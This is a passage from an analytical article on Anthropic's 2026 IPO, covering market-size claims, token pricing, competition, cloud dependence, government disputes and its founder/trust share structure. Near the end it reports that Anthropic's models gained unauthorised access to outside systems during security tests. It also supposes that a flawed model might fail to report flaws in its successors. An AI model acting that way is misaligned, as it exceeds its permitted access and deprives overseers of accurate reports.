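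The two claimed markets also overlap almost entirely. Both companies, like OpenAI, sell AI models that could do the same office work, and each calculated its market as if one seller would get all of that work. An investor who owns both stocks therefore can't add the two figures together.

### From a wage to AI revenue

The labour method prices work at what people are paid to do it. AI companies would be paid less for the same work, because a customer has little reason to switch from a person to a model that costs the same. For example, a spreadsheet does calculations in a second that would once have taken a room of clerks a week, but customers pay far less for it than the clerks' wages for that week.

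Suppose a law firm pays $300 in wages to have a contract reviewed, and an AI model can do the job for a tenth of that. The AI company gets $30 and the law firm saves $270, which it keeps or passes on to its client. At the same discount, the whole $30 trillion market would bring in $3 trillion of revenue for all AI companies together.

Competition could push the price much lower than a tenth. Anthropic charges many customers by the token, a fragment of a word, whatever the work is worth to them. The research firm Sacra (2026), in its profile *Anthropic*, lists the price of the Opus 5.5 model as $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. A 60-page contract is roughly 40,000 tokens. If the model goes through it 20 times and writes 5,000 tokens on each pass, the bill is:

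800,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 + 100,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $5.20

This is less than 2% of the lawyer's $300. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 would cost $2.60 and the more powerful Fable 5.1 $13, a little over 4% of the wage. The number of passes is a guess, and harder jobs can take far more. But these prices depend on the cost of computing and on what rivals charge, not on a lawyer's pay.

The next table applies these percentages to the whole claimed market. It assumes that AI ends up doing half of the $30 trillion of work and that Anthropic gets a fifth of the resulting revenue.

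| AI price as a share of the old wage | Revenue of all AI companies | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |
| 4% | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| 2% | $300 billion | $60 billion |

At a tenth of the wage, Anthropic would have yearly revenue of $300 billion, or 1% of the claimed market. That is close to the $322 billion it would need by 2031 to justify the offer price, according to the earlier five-year calculation. At 2% of the wage, Anthropic would have less revenue than its annualized rate of about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even with AI doing half of the work in the claimed market.

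Market share also affects price. A company with no rivals could charge nearly as much as the wage, so the $30 trillion figure depends on monopoly pricing as well as a monopoly share of the work. If Anthropic has only a fifth of the market, competition would also lower its prices, so its revenue would fall by much more than four-fifths.

### Cheaper work and more of it

The table leaves out new demand, which is the best reason to think it is too pessimistic. If a contract review costs $5, the law firm may review thousands of contracts that nobody would have paid a lawyer to read. Today's wage bill doesn't include that work, so the labour method could understate the market in this respect.

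Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, made a similar argument in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. He thinks Anthropic can cope with falling prices if use of Claude grows fast enough. His example was Vercel, a software company that offers Claude to developers. In Vercel's July figures, the number of tokens rose by 59% and spending rose by 37%, so the average price of a token fell by about 14%.

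Growth like that can easily offset a 14% price cut. If the price drops to a tenth of the full wage, customers have to buy ten times as much work to keep total spending the same, and at 2% of the wage they have to buy fifty times as much. Demand for some kinds of work, such as software testing or searching through scientific data, could grow that much. Demand for work such as preparing annual accounts can't, because a company files only one set a year however cheap accounting becomes.

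Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may use far more tokens than a chatbot to do the same job. Token counts can therefore rise because customers are getting more work done or because each job uses more computing.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, stresses that charging by usage exposes Anthropic directly to falling token prices. Anthropic could reduce this exposure by charging for results. The Morningstar interview includes a prediction that customers will eventually pay for each completed task. A fixed price for a finished contract review would be easier to compare with a lawyer's fee, so Anthropic might keep more of the saving. But if a rival offers an equally good review for less, the price will fall anyway.

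### Can models do a whole job?

Alex Brunicki, a co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, defended the labour method in Nolan's article. Older business software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them, so its makers could charge only for a tool. He said Claude's coding arguably replaces human work "end-to-end", and that the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

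The argument is strongest for programming, because a company can often check code by running it. It is weaker where a person has to review the result. If a lawyer charges $100 for an hour spent checking Claude's contract review, a third of the original $300 still goes to a person. The AI bill is still about $5, so the saving falls from about $295 to about $195.

Anthropic is trying to move into more of this work. Sacra sees an opportunity for it to do a larger share of each assignment in fields such as finance, law and healthcare administration, but says this requires reliable output and connections to each industry's own systems. The accounting and consulting firm PwC reported cutting one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. That is a big improvement for the insurer, but paid hours may not have fallen as much, because a process can also speed up when documents spend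 less time waiting. PwC also sells services based on Claude, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

Anthropic can also lose some of its existing sales when it moves into new industries. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, used Claude until Anthropic released its own product for lawyers. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a *Forbes* report that Sacra cites. So even where AI takes over the work, the revenue may go to a software company that sells to the customer and can switch model suppliers.

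Brunicki himself thought Anthropic's share of the market could easily come under pressure as companies adopted specialised models built on cheaper open systems. His defence therefore supports the size of the market more than it supports Anthropic's valuation.

### Who takes the number literally

Hickey thought the claim was "nonsense" that helped Wall Street and Silicon Valley take money from unwitting investors before a stock market bubble burst. Brunicki was much less hostile. He expected professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement, but thought individuals were more likely to take it at face value because many of them don't build their own financial models.

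Brunicki said professionals would forecast about five years of revenue from Anthropic's current markets, contracts and planned products, and would pay more attention to near-term targets such as the company's 2028 revenue forecast. The 2028 forecast is less than 1% of $30 trillion, and even Damodaran's best case, $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036, is 5%.

In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) also worked from the accounts. They thought Anthropic would struggle to justify a $2 trillion valuation, largely because it had committed to spend so much.

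The $30 trillion may still have some effect on professionals, because it makes the revenue needed for a high valuation seem easier to reach. On the earlier five-year calculation, Anthropic needs about $430 billion of yearly revenue to justify a $2 trillion valuation. That is 29% of the $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend on software, a share that would be very hard for one company to win, but only 1.4% of $30 trillion.

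## What worried investors, and how did Anthropic answer?

Investors who met Anthropic's executives in the summer of 2026 seem to have worried more about who would make money in the AI market than about its size. The questions reported in the press were mostly about cheap rivals, data centres and the US government. Anthropic answered some of them at the time and others only in its October prospectus.

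### The August meetings

凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic最快9月上市 向投资者淡化模型竞争等挑战* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes meetings between Anthropic executives and investors in the weeks before 11 August. Investors pressed the executives on whether cheaper Chinese models would slow Anthropic's growth. They also asked about its tense relations with the Trump administration and growing opposition to data centres across the United States.

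The executives played down the Chinese competition and said they were focusing on offering the most advanced models. Dario Amodei had argued in public that most users want the most intelligent system available, and Chinese models usually trail the best ones by at least a few months. The executives told some investors that Anthropic planned to do more in medicine and biology, which they thought would soften public hostility to AI. There is no record of any answer they gave about the Trump administration.

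Ten days later, CNBC described "testing the waters" sessions in San Francisco with bankers and investors, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic的IPO招股书将把AI反弹情绪列为风险因素*. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, faced repeated questions about competition, including whether open models would reduce Anthropic's profit margins. Investors also asked what would happen if data-centre construction slowed. Rao's answers are not on record either. Neither account names the investors or their firms, and both rely on unnamed sources.

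Outsiders could not check what the executives told investors. Before the filing, AllMind pointed out that Anthropic had published its run rate but nothing else about its income, not even how much it depended on its largest customers.

The S-1 contained far more detail, though nearly a third of its 335 pages were about risks. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose many risks. Still, Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies write these lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning alone is weak evidence that something is likely to happen, and the figures in the prospectus are better evidence.

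### Rival models and falling prices

Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow" (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). That would hurt Anthropic more than Google or Meta, which could fall back on advertising.

The cheapest competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by only about four months on average. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

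Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance had fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. Anthropic's own prices have fallen much less. The calculation tracks the price of 2024-quality answers, which much smaller models can now provide, while Anthropic earns most of its money from its newest models. It cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. But prices of leading models can fall faster than that. In July, OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%.

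The threat to Anthropic therefore depends on how many customers will keep paying for the newest model. Its executives said most users want the newest model, and the prospectus supports this, since models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. But if an open model catches up with each new Claude after about four months, Anthropic has only that long to charge for better performance. Kedrosky expects Anthropic's ability to charge premium prices to decline sharply.

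Rolfes was more optimistic in June. He thought a lead on performance tests fades within a year or so but the difficulty of switching does not. By his figures, Claude Code had 54% of the market for coding tools in large businesses, many of which had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. An open model with the same test scores does not replace that integration.

The developer platform Vercel is a useful test because it routes requests to many companies' models, so its customers can switch easily. Open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the text, its customers must have paid at least about twice as much per token as users of open models did.

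Many developers seem to have moved their simpler work to cheap models while still paying Anthropic for the harder work. Amodei's argument holds for the harder work, but this division may not last, because open models will be able to do more of the harder work next year. Vercel's customers also probably differ from banks and insurers, which change suppliers more slowly.

Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But Anthropic's share of that spending could still fall, so his argument is less reassuring for its shareholders than for the industry.

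The prospectus and its amendment also partly answer the question about margins that investors put to Rao. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin would have been about three percentage points higher on the same sales volume. Anthropic would probably have sold somewhat less at higher prices, so the real effect was smaller, but cheaper models had begun to affect its profits.

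Competition from OpenAI may have hurt Anthropic more than open models did. In September, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had recently called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz wrote that users had disliked three successive versions of Opus and that Astra was impressive. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals.

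Astra and open models were gaining users at the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the third-quarter slowdown. The distinction matters because Anthropic could win customers back from OpenAI with a better model, but that might not bring back customers who have found a free model good enough.

### Will customers keep spending more?

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the corporate-card company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. Businesses pay more than individuals do, so Anthropic is exposed if they cut their AI budgets. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because a rival could suddenly overtake everyone else.

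A finance chief who thinks this way will avoid long contracts, as most of Anthropic's customers have. About four-fifths of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Anthropic's shareholders, however, have to bet several years ahead.

The accounts of the August meetings include no answer to investors' concerns about customers' budgets, but the prospectus does. It reports that existing customers' spending rose ninefold and that large US companies devote less than 0.1% of their expenses to Claude. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, reports that more than 11,900 customers each paid at least $100,000 over twelve months. That figure needs checking against the filing, but if correct, it would mean that spending on Claude had spread well beyond a few enthusiasts.

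Based on these figures, a widespread customer backlash over AI bills looks unlikely soon. A manufacturer that spends a thousandth of its budget on Claude has little to gain from switching. But the average also includes software companies that build their products on Claude. The AI bill can be one of their largest costs, so they have a strong reason to send every task they can to a cheaper model, and they probably have engineers who know how to do that.

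Rolfes warned that if businesses' spending on AI coding levelled off, or spread across specialised tools, Anthropic's revenue base would narrow before it had time to diversify. The plans for medicine and biology that executives described in August could reduce Anthropic's dependence on coding as well as improve the industry's reputation. But hospitals and drug companies usually take longer than programmers to adopt new software.

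By October the slowdown had become the main subject. Rao and other executives briefed major investors in San Francisco, partly to calm their concerns, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that Anthropic would not come close to $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. His prediction seems too confident, since growth of nearly 5% a month would be enough.

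### A shortage of computing capacity

Anthropic can't earn more from customers who want to spend more on Claude unless it has enough computing capacity to serve them. Mills reports that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past. The short-term contracts behind its third-quarter operating loss show that the mistake was expensive.

That is why investors asked Rao what would happen if data-centre construction slowed. Anthropic depends on data centres that haven't been built yet. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus, which the developer TeraWulf is due to deliver in 2027 and 2028. If local opposition delays such projects, Anthropic would have to keep renting capacity at short notice or turn customers away.

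Slower construction would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, and a general shortage would help keep prices up. Anthropic might gain from a shortage if it had secured more capacity than its competitors, but in the third quarter it evidently had not.

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX is a particular weak point. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. By November, Anthropic was reporting a maximum of $120.5 billion, so the companies appear to have expanded the deal. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

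This helps Anthropic's finances, because the company could stop paying if demand fell, but it also puts its supply of computing power at risk. SpaceX sells competing models through xAI and could take the capacity back for its own use. Anthropic usually books capacity more than a year ahead, so it could not easily replace that much in three months. A sudden cancellation is unlikely unless xAI badly needs the machines, because SpaceX would lose a great deal of rent.

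Anthropic responded to the shortage by signing far more long-term contracts, many of which require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. It warned that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. Lenders could then demand early repayment, and Anthropic could lose access to some of its computing capacity when it most needed revenue.

### Five customers and three cloud companies

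Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $8.3 billion in total and an average of about $1.7 billion each. Losing one would cut Anthropic's revenue by about 5%, which it could make up in about a month at the slower growth rate of August and September. Losing several at once would be much worse, and could happen if they all switched to the same better or cheaper model.

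Dependence on the cloud companies is harder to reduce. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. Large businesses often prefer to buy this way because they already have a contract with a cloud provider and have approved its security. A top-five customer may also buy through a marketplace, so investors can't add the top five's share of revenue to the marketplaces' share.

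The cloud companies keep part of each sale, offer AI services of their own, and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes *The Register*'s Brandon Vigliarolo, who complained that much of this power comes from "customers who are also competitors". Kedrosky compared Anthropic to companies whose products ran on Microsoft's Windows in its heyday. Microsoft regularly hobbled those that competed with it, and its threat to cut off one rival's "air supply" drew the attention of the US Justice Department.

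The comparison is useful but too gloomy in one respect. Microsoft gained when a competing program failed, but Amazon and Google would damage their own investment and one of their largest customers if they shut Claude out of their marketplaces. Together they own nearly 30% of Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing with each of them.

The cloud companies have less reason to let Anthropic keep most of the profit. One of them could raise its cut of each sale, for example, or promote its own models more prominently. It would lose a little on its Anthropic shares but keep the whole benefit. Anthropic's best protection is that it sells Claude directly as well as through all three companies, so a customer who gets a bad deal from one can buy it elsewhere.

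These connections could also make a downturn worse. Kitson reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would never arrive. Google and Amazon could suffer both as Anthropic's shareholders and as its suppliers, leaving them less able to support it.

Neither account of the August meetings mentions investors asking about the marketplaces. They may have asked privately, but the public learned how much revenue was involved only when the S-1 came out.

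### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

In August and September, Anthropic cut off customers for breaking its usage rules. Most were AI developers training models on Claude's answers. These customers had provided an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion if that share applies to the first nine months.

The bans explain only a little of the third-quarter slowdown. If these customers provided 6% of sales and Anthropic removed them, on average, at the start of September, it lost about 2% of the quarter's revenue. Without the bans, revenue would have grown about 50% instead of 47%. The effect will be larger in the fourth quarter because the customers will be missing for all three months. On the same assumptions, the ratio of fourth-quarter to third-quarter revenue will be about 4% lower than it would have been without the bans.

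The bans also bear on the competition from cheap models. Some customers had been paying Anthropic for the material they needed to catch up with it, which would lower the prices it could charge later. By cutting them off, Anthropic gave up current sales to protect its lead. This was probably good for long-term shareholders, provided the developers couldn't get the same material through another account or from another company's model.

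Anthropic discovered the violations only after it had booked the revenue, so it may find more. Investors can't tell from the 5% to 7% estimate how many of its remaining customers are breaking the rules.

### The dispute with the US government

In August, Dina named the American government as the first risk to a $2 trillion valuation. Anthropic's conflict with the government began when the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could use to spy on or sabotage military systems. The label can shut a company out of defence work and discourage defence contractors from using its products.

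Anthropic went to court, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 26 October Anthropic had asked for a rehearing before a full court. Companies usually do this after a smaller panel of appeal judges has ruled against them, so Anthropic had probably lost at least part of its case on appeal. It told investors that the litigation was still open.

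The designation has done little visible damage to sales. Anthropic's revenue multiplied during 2026 while the dispute continued, and most of its customers have no connection with the armed forces. If the dispute lasts a long time, Anthropic could still lose government contracts to OpenAI or Google.

Export controls have affected the business more directly. In June, Commerce Department controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models briefly, and the company warned in its prospectus that the controls could return. New models are an obvious target for such controls, and they bring in most of the company's revenue. At the third-quarter rate, withdrawing every model less than six months old for a month would put about $4.5 billion of revenue at risk. The actual loss would be smaller, because many customers would switch to older versions of Claude.

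Anthropic also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety. It said it could face investigations or enforcement that similar companies might not, and that officials could treat it worse in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry. Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could also draw scrutiny from antitrust regulators.

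Anthropic said in the filing that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Shareholders therefore have to accept some political friction. The filing does not name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

Anthropic warned that officials could single it out. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said he didn't think regulation was a hurdle "per se", since it only sets policies that companies have to follow. That is a fair view of industry-wide rules, but it doesn't cover the danger Anthropic described.

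China adds to the political risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) cites a warning in the S-1 that Washington could restrict sales to customers with links to China, which would shrink Anthropic's market. Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models. Anthropic also said that stricter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries develop and grow faster. In the August meetings, its executives had reportedly treated Chinese competition as a minor problem.

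### What the prospectus changed

The prospectus eased the worry about customers' budgets more than any other. In August, investors largely had to trust that businesses would keep buying more, but by November they could see how much existing customers had increased their spending. The share of revenue from new models also somewhat supported Amodei's claim that people want the best system available, although it did not show how long Anthropic could charge extra for one.

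The concern about the cloud companies deepened most, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through these competitors. The worry about computing capacity changed more than it grew. In August, investors feared that Anthropic would have too little, and those who read the filing also had to consider what would happen if it had bought too much.

Anthropic disclosed more disputes with the US government but gave investors no way to estimate their cost. A court could remove the Pentagon's label but could not stop the administration from making other decisions that Anthropic disliked, and a new export control could take effect before the company had time to challenge it.

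## Who controls Anthropic now, and what did it tell shareholders about safety?

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November took on all these risks but got almost no say in how the company handles them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote. Seven founders and a few trustees share control, and the staff could decide some disputes between them.

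### What the directors must balance

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. This duty allows its directors to put safety first but rarely requires them to. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost $5 billion in revenue and reduce the risk of a serious accident by an amount nobody can measure. The directors could delay it, and shareholders would have little basis for a complaint that they had sacrificed profit. They could also release it and say they had weighed the risk. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, protects either choice if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and did not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve.

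So it matters a great deal who picks the directors.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders, staff and other investors | yes | one per share, but 49.9% of the general vote at most |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, unless the law requires one |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | no | elects four of the seven directors |
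| F | a company owned by seven founders (one share) | no | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | no | only on certain limited matters |

**Class A** is the only class on sale to the public. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together the stakes make up roughly a fifth of the class, so the founders have about 60% of the general vote if they all vote the same way.

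Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, cannot vote because their shares are Class N. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the existing shares and Google's at 13.4%, just before the over-allotment. The seven companies in the private sale also received Class N shares. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who can then vote.

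These investors may still have influence as suppliers. Their contracts specify, for example, the conditions under which Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares in its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

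**Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The lawyers who designed the trust explained its purpose in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and they wanted a group of experts to gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

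The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

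Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of these four trustees built a career in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Fontaine may be good at judging whether a chief executive is reliable, but they would have to depend on others to assess a model's reliability.

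**Class F** stock gives the founders their majority, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The founders' company has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can therefore cast the whole 50.1%. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

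Founder control is common among technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the reason, because founders with a very promising business can demand more votes and investors will still want the shares.

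Anthropic's version differs from most because the votes don't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Each founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would still control the general vote while owning about 0.25% of the existing shares. They have pledged to give away 80%, or about $112 billion at the offer price. A founder who does this has less reason to try to raise the share price. That may help the mission, but other shareholders might prefer the person running their company to own more of it.

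**Class E** shares give employees a vote that they can't sell for profit. According to Rijo, employees lose these shares if they join a rival. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

### If the founders and trustees disagree

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it next week because a rival has just launched a better one, but the trustees want three more months of testing.

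The trustees can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and talk to the four directors they elect.

Those four directors can outvote the other three. The board oversees the chief executive, so its majority could tell Dario Amodei to wait and dismiss him if he refused. If one of the four sided with the founders, the trustees could generally remove that director and elect another. The founders could not use their 50.1% to prevent this, because it counts only in the general vote, which fills the other three seats.

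As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could therefore prevail if employees agreed that the trustees were being too cautious, but the trustees' directors would get their way if employees supported the delay. Employees would have the deciding vote in the most serious kind of dispute.

A vacancy on the board could change the result much earlier. The forum user loops (2026) described the board as of 7 October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug maker Novartis. The fourth had been empty since May. In the example, the board would have split three to three. Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest,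 so Amodei could have approved his own release.

The trustees can avoid this by keeping all four seats full. But Zinner notes that one seat requires an additional approval, so they may not be able to fill it on their own.

Some other decisions need the agreement of both the founders and the directors chosen by the trustees. Under Delaware law, a company's board and shareholders must normally both approve a change to its charter. The founders could not drop Anthropic's public benefit status with their 50.1% alone, because a board majority chosen by the trustees could refuse to propose the change. Those directors also could not make the change if the founders opposed it.

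### Staff revolts and stubborn guardians

An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how much the staff can matter. Fortune (2026) recounts that OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in, Altman returned, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

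OpenAI's employees had no formal vote, but they won because the company was worth little without them. Anthropic's staff would have the same leverage even if Class E did not exist. A formal vote gives them a way to settle a dispute without threatening to resign, and it might show the trustees early whether staff support them.

A different problem is that guardians whom nobody can overrule can hurt a company's owner. After the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker kept an independent board to protect its social mission. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. A critic told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them.

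Anthropic's override reduces that danger, but it also weakens the trust when it would matter most. The trustees are there in case the people running the company make a bad decision about a dangerous technology. Those people are the founders and staff, who would have the most to lose from a delay.

### As the founders leave

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes when a founder leaves, so fewer people control those votes. If only three founders remained, two could decide how to cast them. If those three included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two of them could decide without the third.

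If the remaining founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This is the main situation in which public shareholders could decide a vote while the Class F share exists. Even then, the Class A votes include those of the founders and of two charities whose votes Dario Amodei controls under agreements the charities can't revoke.

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders at the company has stayed below three for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors and decide general matters by themselves. The trustees would still choose four directors, because the trust's share has no expiry date, and no founders would be left to organise an override.

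Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will eventually run Anthropic. That could be decades away, since the founders are fairly young and only three of them have to stay. But the choice of trustees is more important than it looks today, because each group of trustees chooses the next.

### What Anthropic said about the danger

Anthropic told investors it wanted to "bring forth an age of miracles". It also gave them a warning that few companies have had to give, that its product might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that could end human civilisation or permanently ruin its future.

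Reporters and critics disagreed about how candid the warning was. Fried (2026) wrote in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic wanted every investor to know its product posed existential risks. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) as a mundane matter. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

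They were probably comparing the prospectus with different things. Any mention of human extinction is startling next to an ordinary IPO filing. Mowshowitz has followed AI safety for years, and the passage looks tame beside what people in that field say about the same risk. His criticism is convincing as a point about emphasis. A company can state in a prospectus that AI may pose catastrophic risks without saying that its own next model might be the cause, or how likely its executives think that is. The list of risks includes human extinction alongside lawsuits and the loss of large customers, so an investor would learn little from it about how worried Anthropic is.

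The most concrete safety disclosure, reported by Nolan, was that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company during security tests. For shareholders, this creates a risk of lawsuits and new regulation. It is also evidence that Anthropic does not always keep its models within the limits it intends, even when testing them for dangerous abilities.

This makes Anthropic's plan to have its models help build better ones more worrying. The process could speed up progress in medicine and other fields, but it would leave people less time to check each model before using it to develop the next. A model with a hidden flaw could also pass it on to its successors, or fail to report it when testing them.

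### Would Anthropic slow down?

Anthropic supports slowing AI development if the whole industry does it. Mowshowitz writes that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what others do, but won't take the other steps alone. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes Amodei as one of the first AI executives to call for a slowdown.

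This condition is sensible. If open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a company that paused alone for that long could lose revenue to open models that were as good as its own and much cheaper. The technology would advance almost as fast without it.

But every AI company can make the same argument. If each waits for the others, none will slow down unless a government or a binding agreement requires them all to do so together. Anthropic's support may help bring about such an agreement, but until then that support costs shareholders very little.

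Anthropic's broader answer to its critics is that money and a place at the frontier serve its mission. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's description of a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". A company with the most advanced models can study their dangers directly, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Both require a great deal of computing power.

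The weakness of this argument is that it gives no point at which Anthropic should stop. Almost any new model or funding round could help the company stay at the frontier, and each gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Protesters gathered on the first day of trading, and people who think the race itself is the danger are unlikely to accept that a better-funded competitor makes it safer.

Anthropic has sometimes put its principles ahead of its commercial interests. For example, its limits on military use of Claude led to the dispute with the government. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is willing to give up more for safety than the filing suggests. If he is right, investors could be surprised by a costly decision that the founders have long been prepared to make. But holding back a leading model while competitors release theirs would be harder than refusing certain customers, and a much better test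 of Anthropic's commitment to safety.

### Employees with millions in stock

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many had joined because of its safety mission. It warned investors that if employees came to believe the company was not living up to its values, morale could fall, people could leave and hiring could become harder.

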